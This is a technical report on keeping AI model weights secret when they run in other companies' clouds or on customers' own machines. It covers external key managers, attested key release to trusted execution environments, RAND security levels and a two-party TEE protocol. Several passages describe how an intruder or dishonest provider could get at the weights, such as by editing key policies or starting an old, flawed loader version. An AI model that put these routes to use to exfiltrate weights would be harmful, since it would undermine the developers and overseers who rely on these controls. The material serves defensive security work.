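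Press reports go further. The Information's *Apple Can ‘Distill’ Google’s Big Gemini Model* cites one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the deal, who said that Apple had complete access to Gemini in its own data centres. Apple could use it for distillation, training smaller models to reproduce a larger model's abilities. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, which draws on other outlets, describes a version of Gemini with 1.2 trillion parameters, modified to run on Apple's servers. It also cites a Financial Times report that the deal is a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence. If these reports are right, Apple has a working copy whatever the contract is called, and how long it may keep that copy depends on the contract's terms.

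In June 2026, Apple introduced five models that it described as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Two others run on customers' devices and two on servers with Apple's own chips, so Apple must have working copies of the models on its own servers. It is less clear whether these are copies of Gemini. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it used "the technologies behind" Gemini, which could mean that it started from Gemini's weights, distilled Gemini or used Google's methods to train new models.

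For AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Google owns the machines and Apple controls the software. Apple's devices send data only to software that Apple has approved, and isolated hardware is meant to keep Google from reading that data. Two years after Smith's interview, the two companies were introducing protection for data in use in a consumer service, although Apple said the full set would arrive gradually over the summer. Apple makes these promises about users' data but does not say who holds the model's weights or the keys to them. Google may have its own copy of the weights because it helped build the model.

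The models on customers' devices, which have 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, would be the hardest to withdraw. If Apple distilled them from Gemini, Google could require Apple to delete the large model when the deal ended, but the smaller ones would already be on customers' phones.

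## External key managers on the large clouds

A developer that only rents machines has given its cloud provider no right to use its weights, and can try to keep the wrapping key from the provider. OpenAI cannot use a key to keep Microsoft from weights that Microsoft has a right to use. The three largest clouds all support external keys. AWS launched its External Key Store in November 2022, using a specification it developed with feedback from makers of key-management systems such as Thales and Fortanix (AWS, 2022). Google's equivalent is Cloud External Key Manager. Microsoft's, the newest, opened as a public preview in July 2026, and customers must ask their account team to turn it on, according to Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview*.

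Importing a key puts it in the provider's own service, as Microsoft explains for Azure, so it does not achieve the same thing as using an external key manager. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* lists key import and the external manager as separate options.

### One request, from the disk to the key manager and back

Suppose a developer keeps encrypted weights on an AWS disk volume and starts a server that needs them. AWS stores the encrypted data key with the volume. AWS describes a path that runs as follows:

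1. The disk service sends the encrypted data key to AWS's KMS and requests decryption. The KMS checks the request against the key's policy.
2. The KMS signs a request and sends it, with the encrypted data key and the name of the outside key, to a proxy. The proxy is a program that the customer runs to translate between AWS and its own key manager.
3. The proxy checks the signature, applies any rules the customer has added, and passes the request on.
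4. The external key manager removes the outer layer of encryption and returns the result through the proxy.
5. The KMS removes an inner layer with key material of its own. It now has the readable data key, which it gives to the disk service.
6. The disk service decrypts the weights as the server reads them.

The data key *d* is encrypted twice, but the weights *W* are encrypted only once, as Encrypt(*d*, *W*). If *a* is AWS's key material and *x* is the outside key, AWS stores the data key as *E* = Encrypt(*x*, Encrypt(*a*, *d*)). The inner layer keeps the readable data key from reaching the customer's proxy and protects the customer if the outside key manager is weak. It also makes the customer depend on AWS, because if someone deletes the matching entry in AWS's KMS, the customer cannot recreate it, even with the outside key. Google Cloud uses the same two layers.

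Azure seems to use only one layer of encryption on the data key. Eviden's *EKM (External Key Management)*, a guide from a company that makes such a key manager, lists the calls that Azure can make: two for information, one to wrap a data key and one to unwrap it. The outside manager therefore handles the unwrapped data key and sends it back to Azure over an encrypted connection. In its guidance on sovereign clouds, Microsoft warns that customers must protect this connection because the data key itself is not encrypted when it crosses. But the single layer also benefits the customer because Microsoft has no layer of its own to withhold. A developer that had kept the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key could presumably decrypt the weights without Microsoft's help.

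### Reasons, logs and refusals

The provider's KMS can reject a request under its policy. The customer can also reject it at the proxy or the key manager, or block all requests by disconnecting the key manager. To reject only some requests, the customer needs to know who is making each one and why.

On AWS, some proxies can restrict the key to chosen users and services. Azure's requests carry identifiers that let the customer match entries in its own log to Microsoft's. But Microsoft points out that an external key manager may be able to confirm only that a request came from the provider's KMS, not which service originally made it. If so, an intruder who got a request past the KMS's checks would get a response from the external manager too.

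Google gives the most information. With a feature called Key Access Justifications, each request carries a code for the reason. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists twelve, including these:

| Code | Reason for the request |
|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | The customer's own account is using its data, for example to load a model |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Google's automated systems are making a backup or reorganising the data |
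| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google staff are fixing a technical fault |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google is checking for fraud, abuse or a breach of its terms |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google is responding to a legal request |
| REASON_UNSPECIFIED | No reason is available, perhaps because of a bug |

A developer could accept only the first code, but Google Cloud says that refusing GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE makes it harder for Google to recover from outages. Google's systems use another code, CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING, when an internal fault prevents them from producing a more precise one. This code can mean either the customer's own access or support work by Google staff. Google recommends allowing it, but a customer who does may approve some of the staff requests it meant to refuse.

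The codes come from Google's systems, so the customer has to trust that they are accurate. Customers can use them only with Assured Workloads, Google's product for regulated organisations. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, only some Assured Workloads packages let the outside key manager enforce the rules, and Google's own KMS enforces them in the rest.

On all three clouds, the customer gets its own log, which the provider cannot edit. The log records when someone unwrapped a data key, but it cannot record what the provider's machines did with the key afterwards.

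### Response times, outages and lost keys

An outside key manager has to answer quickly. On Google Cloud, a request fails after 150 milliseconds, according to *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager*. The limit is 250 milliseconds on AWS, according to Futurex's *Cloud key management*, and also on Azure, according to Securosys' *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management*. Futurex and Securosys both sell key managers for these services. AWS advises customers to choose a region where the round trip to the key manager takes 35 milliseconds or less. In practice this keeps the key manager fairly close to the data centre, so a developer could not comfortably hold the key in California for servers in Singapore.

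AWS also limits each external key store to 1,800 requests a second, according to its *Request quotas*, though it will raise the limit on request. Whether that is enough depends on how the developer stores the weights. If 500 servers each need one data key, they can all get their keys within a third of a second. If the developer splits the model into 500 files, each with its own data key, the same servers send 250,000 requests, which take more than two minutes. Some AWS services reduce the load by keeping a data key in memory and reusing it for several files. Google Cloud says it never caches the outside key and contacts the key manager for each request.

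If the external key manager fails, new attempts to open the data fail too. Google Cloud recommends at least two separate installations of three machines each, with independent power supplies. The cloud provider takes no responsibility for this equipment. On Azure, Microsoft guarantees its service only up to the point where it calls the customer's proxy.

Losing a key is worse than an outage, because no provider can recover the data. Google recommends backing up keys in several places and keeping offline copies of the most valuable ones. Finished model weights are easier to protect from this kind of loss than most data because they don't change, unlike a bank's database. A developer can keep a spare copy of the weights offline under a different key, but then has to guard that copy too.

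Because of these burdens, AWS advises most customers against using its external key product, writing that the risk of outages and delays will "exceed the perceived security benefits" for them.

### Which products accept an outside key

Under AWS's general rule, a service that accepts customer-managed keys for symmetric encryption also accepts keys from an external key store. This covers the disk volumes in the example and should also cover customers' private fine-tuned models on Bedrock, though not the base weights.

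Google Cloud lists nearly sixty services that support external keys, including Cloud Storage, the disks of ordinary virtual machines, Managed Lustre (a fast file system for large computing jobs) and Vertex AI, which customers use to train and serve models. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, are not on the list. This may matter little, because an external key protects the storage from which a chip loads the weights, not the chip's memory. Developers who want a reason with each request to use their key have less choice, since Google excludes some features of its virtual machines and disks from Key Access Justifications.

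It is less clear which services Azure's preview covers. Microsoft says it protects stored data in services that accept customer-managed keys from Managed HSM, its most isolated key service. This excludes some services that accept customer-managed keys, because Microsoft lists support for Managed HSM and the ordinary Key Vault separately, and some services have an entry for only one. Fortanix (2026), in a guide updated in September, describes the preview as "starting with Azure Blob Storage", which holds files of any kind, including weights. A developer could keep a model there under an outside key, but should test any other service before relying on it.

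### Refusing 500 servers at noon

Suppose a developer runs a 2-terabyte model on 500 AWS servers. Each server stores a full copy of the weights on its own encrypted disk volume, and each volume has its own data key. A single key, which the developer holds outside AWS, encrypts all 500 data keys. At noon the developer disconnects the external key manager.

When a server attaches a volume, AWS unwraps the data key once and keeps it in the server's hardware until the volume is detached, as AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains. Suppose that at noon 480 servers are running the model, 12 have attached their volumes but are still loading, and 8 have not yet attached theirs.

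| Servers or event | Result |
|---|---|
| The 480 running servers | They continue to answer users |
| The 12 loading servers | They finish loading and begin to answer users |
| The 8 without a volume attached | They cannot attach it, so they never load the model |
| The model program crashes later, with the volume still attached | It reads the weights from the disk again and continues |
| An operator detaches a volume and attaches it again, or moves it to a replacement server | The attachment fails |

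The developer has stopped 8 of the 500 servers. The other 492 keep running until something forces AWS to unwrap their data keys again. If ten of them fail each day and need replacing, the last will stop after about seven weeks. An operator who wanted to keep the model running could delay this by leaving the volumes attached and avoiding maintenance.

The developer can make the refusal take effect sooner by encrypting the weights with its own software before storing them, which AWS allows with the same outside key. If the program erases the data key after loading the weights, it has to request the key again whenever it restarts, so a crash after noon would stop that server for good. Servers that do not crash keep running, so someone has to shut them down to stop all 500 at noon. A developer that rents the machines can do this itself unless the provider blocks it, but if a serving partner runs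 them, the developer has to ask the partner to do it.

Google warns that reads and writes may fail when the external key manager is unavailable, so servers that read from storage while running might encounter failures sooner on Google Cloud. Weights already in a server's memory would be unaffected there too.

A copy made before noon may still be useful afterward, depending on what the thief copied. An encrypted volume and its encrypted data key are useless while the developer refuses requests, but they could become useful if the developer reconnected the key manager and the thief could still get a request through AWS's KMS. A thief who also has the readable data key can open the volume at any time without contacting the key manager. Readable weights copied from a server's memory also remain usable after noon.

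### What the provider's machines still handle

AWS promotes external key stores for customers who need keys "outside AWS and solely under your control". The wrapping key fits that description, but AWS may still be able to read what the key protects.

AWS's KMS generates the data key and handles it in readable form each time a server needs it. The disk service uses the key for as long as the volume is attached. AWS's guides differ on whether the key is held in the server's hardware or in the memory of the hypervisor, the software that divides the machine among customers, but AWS operates both. The server holds the readable weights in memory while it answers users. At any of these points, a provider willing to break its own rules, or an intruder with the same access, could copy the key or the weights without sending the outside key manager an extra request, so the customer's log would record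 only an ordinary start-up.

Google Cloud acknowledges in its guide that Key Access Justifications governs only the step from stored data to data in use. Google says it protects data in use by other means. It also offers Access Approval, which lets customers authorise Google staff's access to their data, and Access Transparency, which gives customers a record of that access. Both depend on Google's systems to report the access.

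The providers disagree about how much an outside key adds. Google Cloud argues that it lets customers place less trust in the provider, which is fair for stored data. Microsoft says its version is about "meeting specific regulatory constraints, not increasing baseline security", and recommends Managed HSM to most customers instead. Managed HSM keeps the wrapping key in Azure's data centres, in hardware reserved for one customer. Recovering the keys requires a file called the security domain, which the customer protects with several private keys held offline so that no single person can open it. According to Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM*, technical barriers prevent Azure staff from overriding the customer's decisions about who may use a key.

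Microsoft also argues that holding a key outside the cloud can make it less safe. The proxy has full access to the key manager, so an intruder who takes over the proxy may be able to use every key behind it. Customers' staff need passwords for daily maintenance, and customers often keep backups in the same place as the key that opens them. Microsoft sells Managed HSM as an alternative, but the risks are real, and AWS gives similar advice about a product it has offered since 2022. Managed HSM leaves the same gap for a developer worried about the provider itself, because it guards the wrapping key well but then returns a readable data key to Azure's storage service.

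An external key is most useful for weights that nobody is running, such as a model stored for weeks before release or old versions kept for years. As long as no server loads the weights, the provider has no readable copy and cannot make one from storage without sending the developer a request.

An external key manager can also stop an intruder who has taken over the developer's cloud account. In the attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the intruder edits the KMS policy to give himself access. He cannot change the rules at an outside proxy, so a proxy that accepts only the usual servers would block him, though one that accepts every request from the KMS would not.

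The log helps even when the proxy grants a request. A developer that starts 500 servers with one volume each expects 500 requests. If it sees 501, someone has opened an unplanned copy, and the developer can investigate. This check is harder if the weights are in hundreds of files, or if servers start and stop all day.

A developer leaving a provider can also move its weights elsewhere and then destroy the external key. Any forgotten backups then become unreadable, unless someone kept a data key.

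## A design that releases keys only to verified software

An external key manager returns the data key to the cloud provider's systems, which can then read whatever the key protects. In their June 2025 design guide, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to keep the data key from the provider as well. The developer's KMS releases the key only to an agreed program running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. Even the operating system cannot read a TEE's memory, and the hardware disables the debugging tools that would let someone watch or alter the program. If the hardware works as intended, the provider can run the model without being able to read its weights.

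### From an encrypted file to a running model

Before releasing the key, the KMS needs evidence of what is running inside the TEE, which the hardware provides through attestation. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software loaded into it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. The hardware puts these hashes, called measurements, into a document and signs it with its own private key. The KMS can check the signature without having the private key.

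As in ordinary envelope encryption, the developer stores the encrypted weights, *C* = Encrypt(*d*, *W*), and the encrypted data key, *E* = Encrypt(*k*, *d*), with the provider. The two companies agree on a program, the loader, that will decrypt and run the model. The developer enters the loader's measurements in the KMS policy. The release then goes as follows:

1. The provider's machine starts the loader in a TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it. The TEE has no network connection of its own, so everything passes through programs that the provider runs outside it.
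2. The loader generates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key *p*, but only the private key *s* can decrypt it, and *s* stays inside the TEE.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the loader's measurements and *p*.
4. The loader opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends the attestation and *E*.
5. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with its policy. If both are correct, it computes *d* = Decrypt(*k*, *E*).
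6. The KMS returns *R* = Encrypt(*p*, *d*).
7. The loader computes *d* = Decrypt(*s*, *R*) and then *W* = Decrypt(*d*, *C*), and the model can start answering users.

The provider's programs carry every message between the loader and the KMS but cannot read the key. If a dishonest provider replaced *p* with its own public key so that it could decrypt the reply, the KMS would refuse the request because the hardware's signature covers the original *p* and would no longer match. If the provider started an altered loader that saved the weights to a disk, the KMS would also refuse, because the loader's measurements would differ from those in the policy.

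Attestation controls only the release of the key. A TEE that already has the data key can keep using it after the developer disables the wrapping key, just as most of the 500 servers in the earlier example kept running. The two companies could agree on a loader that erases the weights unless the KMS renews its permission every hour, so that a refusal would shut the model down. The provider can switch off the machine at any time.

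Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting weights and protecting users' prompts as independent goals. To protect prompts, the user's software encrypts them so that only the TEE can decrypt them. If the provider instead decrypts the prompts before passing them to the TEE, it can read them even though it can't read the weights.

### Three places for the KMS

The wrapping key still has to be somewhere, and the guide compares three locations.

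| Location of the KMS | What the developer gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account on the same cloud | A ready-made KMS, which may already support attestation | An intruder in the account, or the provider itself, could use the key |
| A machine the developer controls elsewhere | The provider and the cloud account no longer control the key | Requests cross an outside network, and the developer has to build a secure KMS that checks attestations correctly |
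| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE, and no outside connection needs protection | The developer still has to build the KMS, and some TEEs have nowhere to store a key permanently |

Keeping the keys in the same cloud that runs the model is the most convenient choice, but requiring attestation there does not stop the intruder described earlier, who takes over the developer's AWS administrator account. He can add a rule to the key policy that doesn't require attestation, and the KMS will then decrypt for him without his having to break into the TEE.

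Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a KMS on the developer's own machine "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor". That seems too strong. An intruder in the cloud account could no longer edit the policy, but someone at the developer still administers the machine, and an intruder who took over that person's account might be able to change the policy. The developer also becomes responsible for checking attestations. If its KMS accepts a forged one, it will release the data key to the attacker's program.

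This arrangement resembles the external key managers that the large clouds support, but it gives the developer better information. With an external key manager, the developer may see only that the provider's KMS has requested a data key. A KMS that checks attestations identifies the program making the request and encrypts the reply so that only that program can read it.

When the KMS is inside the TEE, no person ever holds the wrapping key. The rules for using the key can be part of the measured code, so changing them changes the measurements. Restarts are a problem, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest running one TEE continuously and keeping the key in its encrypted memory, though they acknowledge that this complicates the engineering. If that TEE failed and no other had the key, the developer would have to encrypt the weights again from another copy. Because the developer would not hold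 the key, it also could not withdraw it unless it had built in a command to do so.

### RAND's two highest security levels

RAND defines five levels of security for weights, the highest two for models whose theft could be dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that these two levels effectively require a KMS inside the TEE. RAND's own requirement is more conditional at level 4 and stricter at level 5.

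At level 4, RAND asks for TEEs "when available". In 2024 it considered TEEs on AI chips new and possibly not ready for production, but it included them because experts overwhelmingly agreed that they were important. It set three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attacks, which TEEs on AI chips did not do at the time. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and exist nowhere else. The TEE must run only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's responses.

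At level 5, the developer stores the weights either on a completely isolated network or in a new kind of hardware security module. Information rarely leaves the network, and only after several people have approved it. The module would hold the weights as well as the key, run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would prevent it from outputting the weights. RAND expected developers to use these modules for every model in service, but knew of none that existed. At this level, RAND also forbids any way of recovering a lost key.

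RAND's rules are hard to reconcile with ordinary cloud hosting. From level 3 upward, they bar any third-party service from accessing the weights, which seems to rule out a serving partner that can read them. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the isolated storage that level 4 requires, although a specially built service might.

In addition to encryption, RAND's level 4 includes hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected area, for example to 5 percent of the size of the weights each year. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would take a compressed copy with 4 bits per weight. For a model with a trillion weights, that copy is 500 gigabytes, so the limit would be 25 gigabytes a year and the theft would take 20 years.

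RAND presents its levels as benchmarks rather than a standard. In May 2025, Thiergart wrote in *Security* that a task force of about 40 people from across the industry aimed to give US developers the option of level 5 within three years. The first version of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, followed in May 2026.

### Code that both sides can check

An attestation identifies a program by its hash, so it is useful only to someone who knows what the program does. The developer wants to be sure that the loader does not copy the weights out of the TEE, and the provider and its users want the same assurance about their prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the developer and the provider own the source code jointly, or that they publish it so that users can read it too. Publishing the code need not reveal anything about the model, because the loader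 is a general program that can serve many models and receives the weights and architecture as encrypted data. The loader must not contain any of the developer's secrets, since anyone with the program could extract them.

Reading the source code is not enough to verify the loader, because computers run a compiled version of the code. A developer that compiles the loader could add a function that reveals prompts, and a provider that compiles it could add one that reveals weights. An intruder in the system that compiles the code could add either function.

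A reproducible build solves this. The same source code and tools always produce a byte-for-byte identical file, so each party can compile the loader and compare hashes. If the hashes match each other and the measurements in the attestation, everyone knows that the TEE is running the code they read. Every stage has to be reproducible, which usually means compiling the program, packaging it with the libraries it needs, and packaging the result for the TEE. Where that is impossible, the guide suggests using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or relying on an outside organisation to build and check it.

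The parties also have to trust or inspect code that neither of them wrote, such as libraries for running models. The guide advises starting from an empty package and adding only what the loader needs. Each new version of the loader has new measurements, so the developer must add these to the policy and remove the old ones. If the old measurements remain and the old version has a known flaw, an attacker could start that version, pass the attestation and exploit the flaw to reach the weights.

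### AI chips with and without a protected mode

A large model runs mostly on accelerators, specialised chips that are separate from the computer's main processor. The weights have to reach them without becoming readable on the way. Some accelerators have a protected mode with isolation, encryption and attestation of their own, and the guide gives Nvidia's H100 as an example. There are two ways to use such a chip:

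- The KMS can release the data key to the accelerator alone. The main processor only passes along encrypted data, so the programs on it need no TEE.
- A TEE on the main processor can decrypt the weights, encrypt them again for the accelerator and send them across. The developer then has to trust two TEEs.

If the accelerator has no protected mode, the provider can attach it to a TEE on the main processor. The weights then cross between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight", and it still needs hardware that lets only the TEE use the accelerator, isolates the accelerator's memory and disables its debugging tools. Alternatively, the provider can treat a whole virtual machine, including its accelerator, as the TEE. That is simpler, but it puts an entire operating system inside the protected area, and a flaw in any part of it could expose the weights.

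The guide treats the accelerator as a single device and excludes the connections between accelerators. This is a serious omission for the largest models, because developers split them across many chips that constantly exchange data.

### A two-sided release, tested in November 2026

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's basic procedure, the developer's KMS checks the TEE. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a service in which two parties check the same TEE before either gives it a secret. One is a client with confidential text. The other is a specialist company that owns an adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes a public model for a particular task. Neither trusts the cloud operator or wants to show its secret to the other party.

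Each party opens its own encrypted connection to the TEE and sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old attestation. The TEE combines this number *n* with the public key *K* of the connection, the party's role, identifiers for the session and the program, and a hash of the log *L* that records how the machine started:

*h* = SHA512(*n*, *K*, role, session, program, Hash(*L*), protocol version)

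The processor includes *h* in its signed attestation. Each party then checks four things, and all of them must hold:

- The signature is valid.
- The processor and its security updates meet the party's requirements.
- The machine started with approved software.
- The value *h* matches this connection, which proves that the party is talking to the TEE and not to something in between.

The adapter's owner then releases a 256-bit key. The TEE decrypts, checks and loads the adapter before it accepts the client's text. It checks each file in memory and uses that same copy, because the operator could otherwise replace the file between the check and its use.

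Li and colleagues ran the service on Google Cloud machines in Singapore, using Intel's TDX technology for the TEE. They tested public models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 400 steps from customer dialogues, 100 dialogue summaries and 32 sets of meeting minutes. Every output was identical to that of the same model running in the same TEE without the protocol. The delays were small:

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
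|---|---|---|---|
| Mean request time without the protocol | 1.59 s | 6.57 s | 10.80 s |
| Mean request time with the protocol | 1.82 s | 6.84 s | 11.07 s |
| Added time | 0.23 s | 0.27 s | 0.26 s |
| From receiving the key to being ready | 9.4 s | 19.2 s | 29.0 s |

The added time hardly depends on the model's size, so it matters less for slower models. But both sets of timings come from inside a TEE, so the added time doesn't include any slowdown from the TEE itself.

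The checks also caught a real change when an automatic update altered three entries in a machine's start-up menu before one test. The processor's security status was still up to date, but the verifier withheld the key because the start-up log no longer matched. The update was harmless, but the design required the verifier to withhold the key. A company with thousands of machines would have to approve every such update in advance, or its model would fail to load.

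The main processor was too slow for large models. In a separate comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model produced about 2 tokens a second on it and 72 on an Nvidia H20 accelerator in protected mode. Li and colleagues verified the accelerator's attestation but did not run the two-sided release on it. They have therefore shown that the protocol works with modest overhead for a small private adapter on a public model. They have not shown that it works for a secret model with hundreds of billions of weights spread over many accelerators.

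### Services that already rely on TEEs

Several smaller companies sell access to models in TEEs, mainly to assure customers that nobody can read their prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reviewed their record after a run of recent security incidents. In one investigation, the researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts sent to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which offers only TEE-based services. Phala had left the affected server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and an intruder had also got in through a monitoring system outside the TEE. A developer had reported similar problems at Phala before.

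NEAR AI's case is more worrying for model weights. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code through a flaw in the open-source program that NEAR AI used to serve models inside its TEE. The company had not set an administrator password, and a second flaw let outside requests through. The TEE hardware worked correctly, and an attestation would have confirmed that the TEE was running the published program, which contained the flaw. If a developer's KMS had released a data key to that program, the attacker might have been able to read the weights.

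Public code helps only if somebody finds its flaws. A company called teemoon had pointed out the missing password in August but missed the two flaws that the attacker used. Miller also describes a weakness in the encryption offered by Venice, a reseller, that could have let whoever controlled Venice's servers read the model's answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025, and of no programme that pays outsiders to report flaws in it. A leading developer could afford far more checking, but it would also attract more capable attackers and might use much of the same open-source software.

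### Chip makers, verifiers and physical access

With attested key release, the developer must trust the chip maker instead of some of the provider's staff. The chip maker designs the isolation and controls the keys that sign attestations. Someone who stole a signing key could produce a valid attestation for any program. A developer worried about the provider itself therefore gains less when the provider is also the chip maker. On Google Cloud machines with Intel's TDX, Intel vouches for the TEE and Google owns the machine, while AWS does both on its Nitro system. However, AWS promises in its service terms that its operators have no access, and the guide notes that an outside company has examined the design.

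Whoever checks the attestation must also do so correctly. For example, the KMS must reject a TEE in debugging mode, because someone outside could read its memory. Li and colleagues verified the Nvidia accelerator with a service run by Nvidia, so in that test the chip's maker also confirmed that it was genuine.

Physical protection is the weakest part. The provider keeps the machines in its own buildings, and RAND found in 2024 that the TEEs on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Someone who controls the machine may also learn something about a program from its timing and memory use, without reading the memory itself. Li and colleagues cite research on such attacks against Intel's TDX and do not claim to prevent them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt an industry definition whose aim is to make reading a TEE's contents uneconomic rather than impossible. This is reasonable for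 most data, but a government might consider a leading model's weights worth an expensive attack.

### Whether leading developers serve their models this way

As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have said publicly that it releases the keys to its largest models only to attested software. The 2025 guide, which Anthropic helped write, is a set of design principles. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for running models in TEEs, points out that Anthropic published no implementation others could use. It also finds Google's service, Private AI Compute, difficult to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor the compiled program. Apple uses isolated hardware in Google's cloud for its most capable model, but its promises concern users' data rather than model weights.

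In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse without showing OpenAI the prompts. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), customers can keep their data on their own systems or have OpenAI store it under keys that they control. Like customers' keys on Bedrock, these keys protect prompts and answers but not the weights.

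On 25 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing a second product, Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it processes customers' data in "attested confidential environments" that OpenAI cannot see into. Since the model has to run in the same place as the data, its weights are presumably inside the TEE too. OpenAI could encrypt the weights so that its cloud providers cannot read them, but its announcement was about customers' data. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for this work, calls the field "an open area of exploration" and lists software updates and incident handling among the unsolved problems.

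Customers who checked the attestation themselves would learn which program handles their prompts, but not what else the developer's KMS policy permits. The developer might also release the same data key to ordinary servers, where a copy of the weights would have none of the TEE's protection.

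## Models delivered to machines the customer runs

A bank or ministry may want to run a closed model on its own hardware so that its prompts never leave the building. The developer may agree only if the customer can't get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement in which a TEE keeps the weights from a cloud provider. On the customer's premises, the TEE has to keep them from the customer, who owns the machine and can open its case.

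Customers and developers both have reasons for caution. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. Developers can point to the Mistral leak, in which a customer's employee posted the company's model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, according to NHIMG's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Weights*.

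NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, or blueprint for other companies to build from, for this situation. It is titled *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* and was last updated on 1 June 2026. Its *Introduction* contrasts the older choices of selling access over the internet, which protects the developer's weights, and handing over open weights, which protects the customer's data. NVIDIA says its design protects both.

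### The parties in NVIDIA's design

The developer prepares a virtual machine image, a file that contains an operating system and the software for running the model. It encrypts the weights and delivers them to the customer with the image. The customer starts the image in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that covers the main processor and the accelerators. A key service checks the TEE's attestation and then releases the key that decrypts the weights.

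NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties:

| Party | What it controls | What NVIDIA does not trust it with |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the image and the policy for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Customer, as owner of the data | Who may use the model, how they handle data, and how long anyone keeps it | Readable weights and keys |
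| Platform operator | The servers, their firmware, the network and storage | Readable weights, keys and the memory of the running model |
| Supplier of the TEE software | The tools for start-up and attestation | The model's keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Application developer | The software through which users reach the model | Readable weights and keys |
| Key-release authority | The approved measurements, the release policy and the KMS | Administration of the servers, by default |
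| End user | Its own prompts and files | The model's internals and any administrative control |

A bank could fill several of these roles, because it owns the data, may operate the servers and may write the application. NVIDIA's rules deny it access to the readable weights in all three roles.

The developer's image can also put the customer at risk. In the version NVIDIA tested, nobody can log in to the image remotely, so the customer can't inspect the software while it runs. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against a malicious image or flaws in the software that runs the model. The customer can limit the damage by letting the machine connect only to the key service and a few other approved addresses. But those connections are encrypted, so the customer may not be able to see what the image sends over them.

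NVIDIA thinks the parties usually don't need to read each other's source code, as long as they agree on the measured software, the permitted connections and the logging rules. It accepts that more sensitive deployments may need source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds. A bank that mainly wants to keep its prompts from the developer has good reason to ask for one of these.

The tested hardware also limits which models a customer could run. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a test server with eight accelerators and a combined accelerator memory of about 760 gibibytes. The 2-terabyte model in the earlier examples would not fit, but a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, about 500 gigabytes, would. For larger models, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that extends the protection to 72 accelerators and the links between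 them, which the 2025 guide left out. NVIDIA also says protected models run at up to 98 percent of normal speed, which is a vendor's best case.

### Who should run the key-release authority

The key-release authority decides whether the model can start. It keeps the list of approved measurements, sets the rules for checking attestations and configures the KMS. NVIDIA separates this job from running the servers because anyone who did both could approve and start a program that copies the weights.

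NVIDIA is less clear about who should control the keys. Its *Conclusion* gives control to the developer, while its table of parties lists the authority as a separate role. *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* assigns ownership of the key service jointly to the authority and the virtual machine platform provider. The example with Fortanix, which makes key managers, divides responsibility most clearly. The developer sets the policy for the model's key, and the customer sets the policy for infrastructure and availability.

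Fortanix can host the key service itself, or the parties can install it on the customer's premises. The second option puts the wrapping key in the customer's building, so the developer relies on Fortanix's product to enforce its policy against the customer, who owns the machine.

Four kinds of organisation could run the authority. The table compares them for a model on the customer's own servers.

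| Who runs it | Who can cut off service by refusing the key | Who can leak the key |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer, on its own | The developer's staff or an intruder there, but the developer has the weights already |
| Customer | The customer only | The customer, which also has the encrypted weights and could open them |
| Cloud provider | The provider, and the developer if the provider follows its instructions | The provider's staff or an intruder there, who would still need the encrypted file |
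| Independent company | That company, and whoever its contract allows to give it orders | That company's staff or an intruder there, who would also need the file |

A developer that cares only about its weights should run the authority itself, because this adds no other company that could leak them. But the customer then depends on the developer. If the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or quarrels with the customer, the model will not start again.

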